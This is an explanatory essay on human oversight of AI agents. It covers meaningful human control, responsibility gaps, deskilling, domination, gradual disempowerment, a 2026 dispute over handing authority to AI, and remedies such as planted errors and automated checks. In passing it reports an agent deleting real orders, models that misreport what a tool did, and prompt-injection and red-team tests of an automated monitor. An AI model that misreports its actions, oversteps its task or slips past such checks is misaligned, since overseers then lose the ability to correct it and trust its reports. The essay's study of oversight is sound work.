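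The first condition, **tracking**, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, even when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that correctly separated photos of wolves and huskies, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with engineering theories of control, which focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine.

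The developer wanted the orders deleted because they were fake, but the script selected them by their discount code. If no real customer had used the code, the script would have deleted exactly the right orders and still failed the condition, just as the software did when it sorted the photos correctly.

The second condition, **tracing**, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for deciding to drink.

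The developer knew that the shop would hold them responsible for the database, but did not understand the script. The agent's supplier may know more about the kinds of mistake the agent makes, but it has never seen the shop's orders and may think the customer is responsible for those mistakes. Whether anyone meets the condition depends on whether the developer was in a position to understand the script. They probably were if they could have opened it and spotted the problem in a minute.

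| What happens at the shop | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The script selects by discount code, and nobody could realistically have known | No | No |
| The script selects by discount code, and the developer skipped an easy check | No | Probably |
| The agent separates real orders from fake ones reliably, but only the supplier knows its limits and only the developer accepts responsibility | Yes | No |
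| The agent separates them reliably, and the developer knows its limits | Yes | Yes |
| The developer has the agent delete real orders to hide a mistake | Yes | Yes |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept cases like the one in the last row. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and therefore to blame. Their account also doesn't require a person to approve each action. A reliable agent used by a developer who understands its limits could run for hours without asking for approval and remain under control, while an agent that asks at every step might not be.

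The conditions are hard to apply precisely because people can disagree about whose reasons matter and how reliably a system must respond to them. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory deliberately leaves open how much understanding the tracing condition requires, so that designers can adapt it to different settings. He also argues that reasons don't always favour one option. Suppose a shop has a privacy reason to delete old customer records and a customer service reason to keep them, and neither clearly outweighs the other. An agent that deletes the records has not ignored the shop's reasons, but those reasons don't explain why it deleted the records rather than keeping them.

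### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system causes harm and several people seem responsible, but none had the knowledge and control that blame normally requires. Kozlovski's example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. People asked whether the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed the car on the road or Uber itself should be held responsible for her death. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases are real responsibility gaps.

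Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. Kozlovski distinguishes three:

- **Accountability:** The person deserves blame or praise.
- **Answerability:** The person is in a position to explain and justify what happened.
- **Attributability:** The action reflects the person's own values and commitments.

The developer may be partly accountable for approving a script without reading it. We can infer little about their values from the deletion, except perhaps that they were careless. They would also struggle to answer for it, because they can explain why they approved the script but not why the agent chose the discount code. Punishing them would not give customers that explanation.

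The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

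Approval prompts could easily create moral crumple zones. Each approval records that a person agreed, whether or not they understood the request. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a rule that blamed whoever clicked would have blamed most of them.

A careless click can still be the developer's fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who have a duty to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their job, but who have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this. If one of those people failed, that person may be responsible instead of the pilot. Similarly, the developer bears more of the blame if they had time to read the script and ignored it. The employer bears more if its targets left no time for reading, and the supplier does if the prompt hid what the script would do.

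Margondai and colleagues propose that responsibility should return to a person only once they have shown they can take over. Until then, the person would share it with the system's developers, the organisation that deployed it and the bodies that authorised it. This would protect workers whose employers let their skills lapse. But a worwho deliberately avoided practice would also escape some responsibility, unless responsibility were traced back to that choice.

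### Competence and values of one's own

Someone can approve every action an AI agent takes and still lose some independence in their work. Buijsman and colleagues study autonomy within a domain, such as medicine or programming, so a doctor could lose autonomy in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. Autonomy in this sense consists of the competence to make informed judgements in the domain and values there that are genuinely the person's own.

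AI can reduce competence immediately by giving no sign that it is failing. A radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows the image will be inaccurate. An AI system often gives no such warning when a case is unusual. An agent might report a lucky guess and a careful repair with the same confidence, so the developer cannot tell which one needs checking.

Over time, people may also lose confidence in their own judgement. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors who had relied on AI became less sure of their ability to diagnose patients. Such a doctor might still recognise a wrong suggestion but hesitate to reject it.

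People's values can change without them noticing. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those who had help from a writing assistant biased for or against social media were more likely than a comparison group to express views that matched its bias, both in their posts and when researchers later asked for their own views. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it did not.

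Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it and judge whether it fits who they are. Suppose an agent always proposes the quickest fix. After a year of accepting these fixes, a developer judges code only by whether the tests pass, and no longer cares whether colleagues will understand it. This would be an ordinary change of mind if the developer had considered it and agreed, but the new standard is not really theirs if they couldn't have noticed the change.

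The writing experiment measured opinions shortly after a single session, so it does not show that such changes last or accumulate. People also absorb standards from colleagues without noticing, and few would call all of those standards inauthentic. AI's influence may differ in scale, since a single supplier's model can push thousands of developers in the same direction.

Buijsman and colleagues worry more about lost judgement or changed values than about a programmer losing the ability to write code without help. They expect competence to be easier to restore, since someone whose values have changed may not want the old ones back.

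### The master and the servant

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes a struggle in which one person submits and becomes the other's servant. The master gives orders and enjoys the results, while the servant works on things directly, and so develops skill and sees their own ability in what they make. The master comes to depend on the servant's work. He also wants recognition, but the servant's recognition means little to him because he does not see the servant as an equal.

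Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, applies this story to automation in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015). He argues that remaining the master of machines is a more serious problem than being enslaved by them, which people often fear. Masters become vulnerable because they depend on machines, and alienated because they no longer deal with the world directly. He also questions whether "master" and "slave" are good terms for people and machines, and draws attention to the power that automation gives some people over others.

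Hegel's account of work fits the accountants in northern Europe, who received correct reports for years and forgot how to produce them. His account of recognition fits less well, because few people use an agent to gain its respect. Hegel's servant also acquires a skill that could be the basis of independence, whereas an agent's work improves the position of its supplier.

### Unfreedom under a kind master

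Republican philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) hold that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, calls such power domination. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master is willing to let him.

On this view, Claude Fable 5's users were already dependent on another's will before the US government acted on 12 June, because the government could have the model withdrawn and they had no say. The test is what a supplier or government could do unchecked, however well it behaves. Contracts, courts and rival suppliers can limit this power. A worker's own skill can too, since someone who would lose half their output without an agent finds it harder to refuse new terms.

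The manager's dependence on the agent that sorts her mail seemed harmless when the agent was perfectly reliable and nobody could turn it against her. Republicans would insist on the second condition. In their view, a supplier that could turn the agent against her would dominate her even if it never did so. The supplier is a more plausible dominator than the agent, because republicans usually understand domination as a relation between people or groups with wills of their own.

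### The comparison with doctors, lawyers and staff

People already hand important decisions to others whose work they can't check. Patients cannot assess a surgeon's technique, clients sign contracts they only partly understand, and managers don't read every letter their staff send. If this is compatible with freedom, delegating to an AI agent could be too. *Who's in Charge?* treats deference as a problem only when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that conflict with their own values.

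The comparison works best when a person sets the goal, can change provider and can rely on someone else to check the work. Medicine has strong checks of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* points out that doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health, so they could disempower people. Medical institutions respond by requiring ethical training and making patient autonomy a central principle. Doctors can also lose their licence. AI agents aren't licensed, so users have to rely on whatever contracts and laws bind the supplier.

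Second opinions are also less useful if they come from similar systems. Two agents built on the same model are more likely than two doctors to make the same mistake. A user might take their agreement as confirmation even though it adds little.

The most important difference is who keeps the skill. When patients leave an operation to a surgeon, surgeons as a profession get the practice. One developer who leaves fault-finding to agents is in a similar position to the patient, but if every developer does so, there may eventually be nobody who can judge the agents' work.

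### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* looked for harm to people's autonomy in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude rate each conversation for three risks: distorting the user's beliefs, replacing their value judgements, and taking over decisions that should reflect their values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or what they did next.

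Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence that a user had acted against their values in 0.018%. The researchers consider these last two figures lower bounds, since people may never return to the chat to say they regret something.

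The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked the AI to write messages to their romantic partners and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential were rated above average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. People may therefore approve of a harmful conversation until they recognise the harm. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell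 whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or users had begun choosing different conversations to rate.

*Who's in Charge?* studied chats, not agents at work, and its first filter removed purely technical tool use. The low rate of disempowerment it found for software is mildly reassuring about coding agents. But software work involves fewer personal values, so the study would not count most lost programming skill as disempowerment. Its results are more relevant to an agent that handles mail. A chat user still has to send the message, which gives them a last chance to reconsider, but an agent can remove that step.

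### Gradual disempowerment

Two of the four researchers behind that study also worked on a broader argument about society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system planning to take over. They reason in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
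2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply by being needed, because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
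6. If all of these systems drift far enough from what people want, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. In the end, they may be unable to meet even basic needs.

A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its rulers do not care about them. It has less reason to do so if its revenue comes from taxing AI companies' profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay for labour in the United States has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century. Much of ordinary people's influence as consumers comes from those wages.

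Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people even easier to replace. *Who's in Charge?* suggests an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects people's values less well, important work could drift from human values while people still do part of it.

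Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose their say in the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity because output would be growing quickly.

One objection is that earlier technologies displaced workers and still left most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those technologies took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI might eventually do both. This reply depends on AI outperforming people at almost everything. If customers still pay for human teachers, carers or craftspeople, workers will keep some income and bargaining power, though perhaps much less than today.

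People might also notice the danger and act together to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from replacing people would use their wealth to turn voters and governments against restrictions. This would make resistance difficult, but it could still succeed, as governments have restricted profitable practices before, including child labour. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that a state can still overrule a leading AI company, but it doesn't show that citizens can control the state.

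*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong because mass unemployment or political conflict could disrupt the investment, chip production and power supply that AI progress depends on. EconoTimes notes that Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable. The evidence on agents at work supports early parts of their argument, such as companies reducing human review as output grows, but gives little basis for judging whether the later steps will follow.

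### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to systems far more intelligent than themselves. Citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. The argument is that if AI can prevent deaths better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often spoken in favor of human control.

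Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Both work for competitors of Anthropic, and neither named it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already given a lecture criticising a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stressing that the views were his own.

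In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than extinction. Teslo objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own future. Republican political theorists would agree, since they hold that a ruler's benevolence does not make its subjects free.

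Amodei rejected the report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Mills, he had said in February that society would want to turn some life-critical decisions over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

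These statements are compatible if letting AI carry out a task is different from letting it govern. A city could let AI drive its ambulances while elected officials decide where they go first. Tracking and tracing could both hold there if the ambulances follow those priorities and someone who understands the system is responsible for it. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that carrying out tasks and governing will stay separate by themselves. If officials also let AI collect the evidence, compare the options and draft the priorities, each step is only a task, but the officials may end up approving priorities they can no longer judge.

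## Ways to keep skill and control, and how well they work

People who approve an AI agent's work need to be able to judge it as well as refuse it. Researchers, companies and medical societies have proposed ways to protect people's attention, make them think before accepting an answer, and keep them in practice. Experiments have tested some of these methods, mostly using tools simpler than agents, with mixed results.

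### Protecting attention

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies for weak oversight. They present two as their own ideas and take the rest from earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation. The table shows the main remedies and how far researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Intended effect | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a batch of finished work | Fewer interruptions, related changes side by side | Proposed | The actions have already happened |
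| Let software check routine actions | Attention saved for harder decisions | Tested on coding agents | Misses limits that users leave unstated |
| Plant known errors | Reveals whether reviewers still notice | Tested as a measurement, proposed as a remedy | Surveillance |
| Track how fast and how often people approve | Reveals fading attention | Proposed | Surveillance, and people can game it |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Rested reviewers | Proposed | Staff time |
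| Answer before seeing the AI's answer | Independent thinking | Tested on other AI tools, mixed results | Extra effort |
| Work regularly without AI | Skill stays in use | Proposed | Lower output |
| Keep reviewers separate from those who gain by approval | No reason to wave work through | Proposed | More staff |

In batch review, a person makes one larger decision about an agent's work instead of many small ones. The online shop's developer would let the agent finish repairing the discount code, then read all the changes together. This would make it easier to notice that the agent had also altered the tax calculation. But it would not have saved the 300 real orders, because the script would have deleted them before the review. Batch review therefore suits work that people can undo, and the agent needs firm limits on everything else.

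*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI-assisted social science. People make a few decisions about method before they can see the results, so they can't pick the method that gives the most appealing answer. The paper concludes that this kind of workflow can reduce failures. The study did not record how long people spent on each decision or what they looked at, so their judgement may have contributed less than the rest of the design.

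Planted errors can reveal a careless reviewer quickly. Suppose the shop adds one fake dangerous request a day to the developer's 200 prompts. A developer who catches four in five would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, while one who catches as few as Anthropic's testers did would do so nearly two-thirds of the time. This test would take three days, whereas three real dangerous requests would take about three weeks to arrive and could do damage.

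Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss an error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Anthropic's experiment supports planting errors as a way to measure attention, but it did not test whether telling people what they missed makes them more careful. The planted errors must also resemble real dangers, or reviewers will learn to recognise only the planted ones.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Measures also lose their value once people aim for them. For example, if a company rewards time spent on reviews, a reviewer can leave the window open and do something else.

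Breaks and rotation work even when people don't notice that they are tired. But Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, and 5% later on. Even if rest fully prevented that decline, they would still miss more than four in five.

Reviewers also need a reason to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny, such as targets to maximise output. The software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests set a target of this kind.

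### Answering before the AI does

People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own. A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think at the moment of decision, for example by hiding the AI's answer until they have given theirs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, or worked without AI. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient.

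| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people were right slightly less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. The designs could be worthwhile when accepting a bad suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a good one. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

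Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong. A supplier that chose designs by user ratings might therefore remove the most protective ones. The forcing designs significantly improved complete answers, including the replacement, only for people who enjoy demanding thought.

Later studies are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The paper also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Making an agent's requests easier to check may therefore help. A prompt that reads "delete 1,300 orders,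 300 of them paid" takes seconds to judge, while the script behind it might take minutes.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answer. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Those who saw the analysis from a customised GPT-4 first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after seeing it. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the analysis first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

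The AI scored 87% by itself, so following it was usually right. Answering first is more useful when the AI is often wrong or when people need the practice. The trial did not test the doctors' unaided skill afterwards. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, and its analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to follow those answers. To get a real second opinion, they would have had to withhold their answers until the AI had finished.

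Committing to an answer could also make people defend a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's conclusion. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or reinforce a wrong first estimate.

An agent's plan is harder for users to predict than a diagnosis, so designers can instead ask them questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three of the tasks. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

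People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered changes missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither kind of question was clearly better than asking no questions. Users still found the questions about changes more helpful.

Adjusting for differences between participants and tasks reversed the order of the four groups. It also moved the tasks with planted errors from lowest accuracy to highest. This may be because the adjusted analysis accidentally counted wrong answers as right. If it did, the corrected analysis would favour examining assumptions over having no questions. Otherwise, the analysis suggests that examining assumptions made people less accurate. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak support for either conclusion.

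### Help that leaves work to do

Hints can protect learning because the learner still has to find the answer. This may explain why the version of ChatGPT that gave hints did not lower exam grades in the high school mathematics experiment.

Guidance can work in a similar way for physical skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a robot while AI displayed the path of an expert's movements. In a final test without guidance, they outperformed a comparison group on six measures. The trainees had made all the stitches themselves, whereas a developer who delegates a code repair may do none of the work.

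*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes SHIELD, an add-on for coding agents. Each time the coding agent makes a change, it records its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. Other AI agents use this record to look for ideas the developer may not understand.

In one example, an agent repairs a system that resends failed payment notifications. The repair makes the system wait longer after each failure and adds a random delay. SHIELD queues a question about this method, which the developer can answer at any time. If the answer reveals a gap in understanding, SHIELD offers a short lesson and later checks whether the developer understood it.

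The queue doesn't interrupt people, but a busy developer can ignore it. Explaining a fault to developers after the repair also gives them no practice in finding it. Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype and plan to test its effect on learning.

Chou and colleagues tested Vibe-GUIDE, a tool that draws a map of what each part of a program does and highlights the parts an agent has changed. They randomly assigned 16 developers to use a coding agent with or without the map. Everyone completed three tasks that built on each other, then answered questions about the program.

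The map made little difference to scores on the main test of understanding, with medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. Developers with the map earned more of their points for knowing how parts were connected, and fewer for knowing where the code was. They also kept a steady pace, while those without it typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first. The map may have saved its users from having to work out the program again each time, although the groups were very small.

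All eight developers who had the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. They trusted the agent somewhat less than the developers without the map did, which could help them catch errors if it led them to check more.

### Practice without the system

The aviation industry encourages pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI*. The paper proposes a minimum amount of unaided practice for doctors too. It also cites the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. Such tests could detect a loss of skill before it harms patients.

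Medical groups call this kind of practice "AI-off". Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommend it on behalf of the European Society for Organ Transplantation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how it could work in training. Trainees would first assess a case themselves, then see the AI's recommendation and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Teachers would judge the explanation, so a trainee who disagreed with the AI for good reasons could do better than one who agreed without understanding why.

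BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainees have the greatest need to practise reasoning without AI, because those who have never reasoned alone may not recognise a flawed assumption in its answer. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) surveyed 118 lung specialists, of whom 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI and 70% supported a minimum number of unaided procedures. The survey recorded opinions in a field that still uses little AI, and it did not measure skill.

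The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to maintain skill. After doctors got the AI tool, they still did about 47% of examinations without it, but they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. If the tool caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Training with the AI turned off might work better because trainees have to commit to a judgement and then get feedback, but that needs testing.

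Practice also reduces output. The developer in the earlier example closed 16 cases a day with an agent and, before losing any skill, 10 without it. One unaided day a week would lower the week's output by 6 cases, or 7.5%. If that practice kept the developer's unaided output from falling to 8 cases a day, it would save 2 cases on each day the agent was unavailable. The agent would have to be unavailable about three days a week for these savings to make up for the lost output, and the developer would then get plenty of practice anyway.

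The better reason to practise is to catch the agent's serious mistakes. Such practice may not require a whole day. A developer could trace one difficult fault a week before looking at the agent's diagnosis, which would combine practice with answering first. Trainees probably need more practice than that.

### Legal duties and fallback plans

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene in, reverse, override or disregard them. Kourounis and colleagues explain that most AI that helps diagnose or treat patients counts as high-risk. An agent that repairs a shop's checkout page normally would not count as high-risk.

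The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that rules of this kind contain little about whether overseers can realistically follow them at every decision. Planted errors could help test this. A hospital that knew its doctors caught 90% of planted errors would have better evidence of effective oversight than one that could only show that they had an override button.

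Organisations also need a plan for losing the system. In Marchi and Corbetta's survey, 74% of specialists were concerned that hospitals would become fragile if AI failed or was unavailable. A plan should list the steps the system carries out without staff seeing them. The accountants who lost their software had no such list, and reports kept going out after one of those steps had stopped. A company could rehearse by having staff do a sample of work by hand and comparing the results with known correct answers. Checking only whether staff finished on time could miss errors like the accountants'.

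### Should people still check routine actions?

Anthropic recommends leaving most routine checks to software and having people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its main evidence is that its automated check caught far more planted commands than its testers did. Developers can also fix the faults they find in software. Anthropic improved the check after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the check should never approve, such as sending passwords outside the company.

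Some of Anthropic's other evidence is less persuasive. In a test of attacks that hid instructions in material an agent would read, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded without the check, so there were very few successful attacks for it to prevent. Anthropic also reports that business users who adopted the check produce about 25% more pull requests, but those users may already have been more productive, and colleagues have to review the extra work.

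Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks, but as a supplement to human review. Like Bainbridge, they worry that automation leaves people unprepared for rare, serious cases, because people who no longer check ordinary actions could lose the practice they need for high-stakes ones.

The best reply is that approval prompts never gave developers much useful practice, since approving another test run teaches them little about tracing a fault. If prompts take nearly an hour a day, as in the earlier example, an employer could automate those checks and give developers that time to investigate faults unaided. This would address much of Mitchell and colleagues' concern, but only if the employer didn't use all the saved time to increase output.

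Another reply is that people will adapt, so designing around today's weaknesses could be a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with changing agents. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them more likely to make up tools that don't exist or misreport what a tool had done. People who had learned to spot an older model's mistakes might then miss the new ones.

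Better explanations and records might also solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can fully make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise. Others expect AI to become so well aligned with people's wishes that it no longer needs close supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a system serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail one of them.

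For routine commands, the evidence favours automated checks if users state their limits clearly. It does not show how much practice people then need to judge the remaining cases. A company could test this by giving all its developers the automated check and randomly assigning half of them to practise finding faults unaided for two hours a week. After six months, it could plant serious faults in the agents' pull requests and compare how many each group caught.
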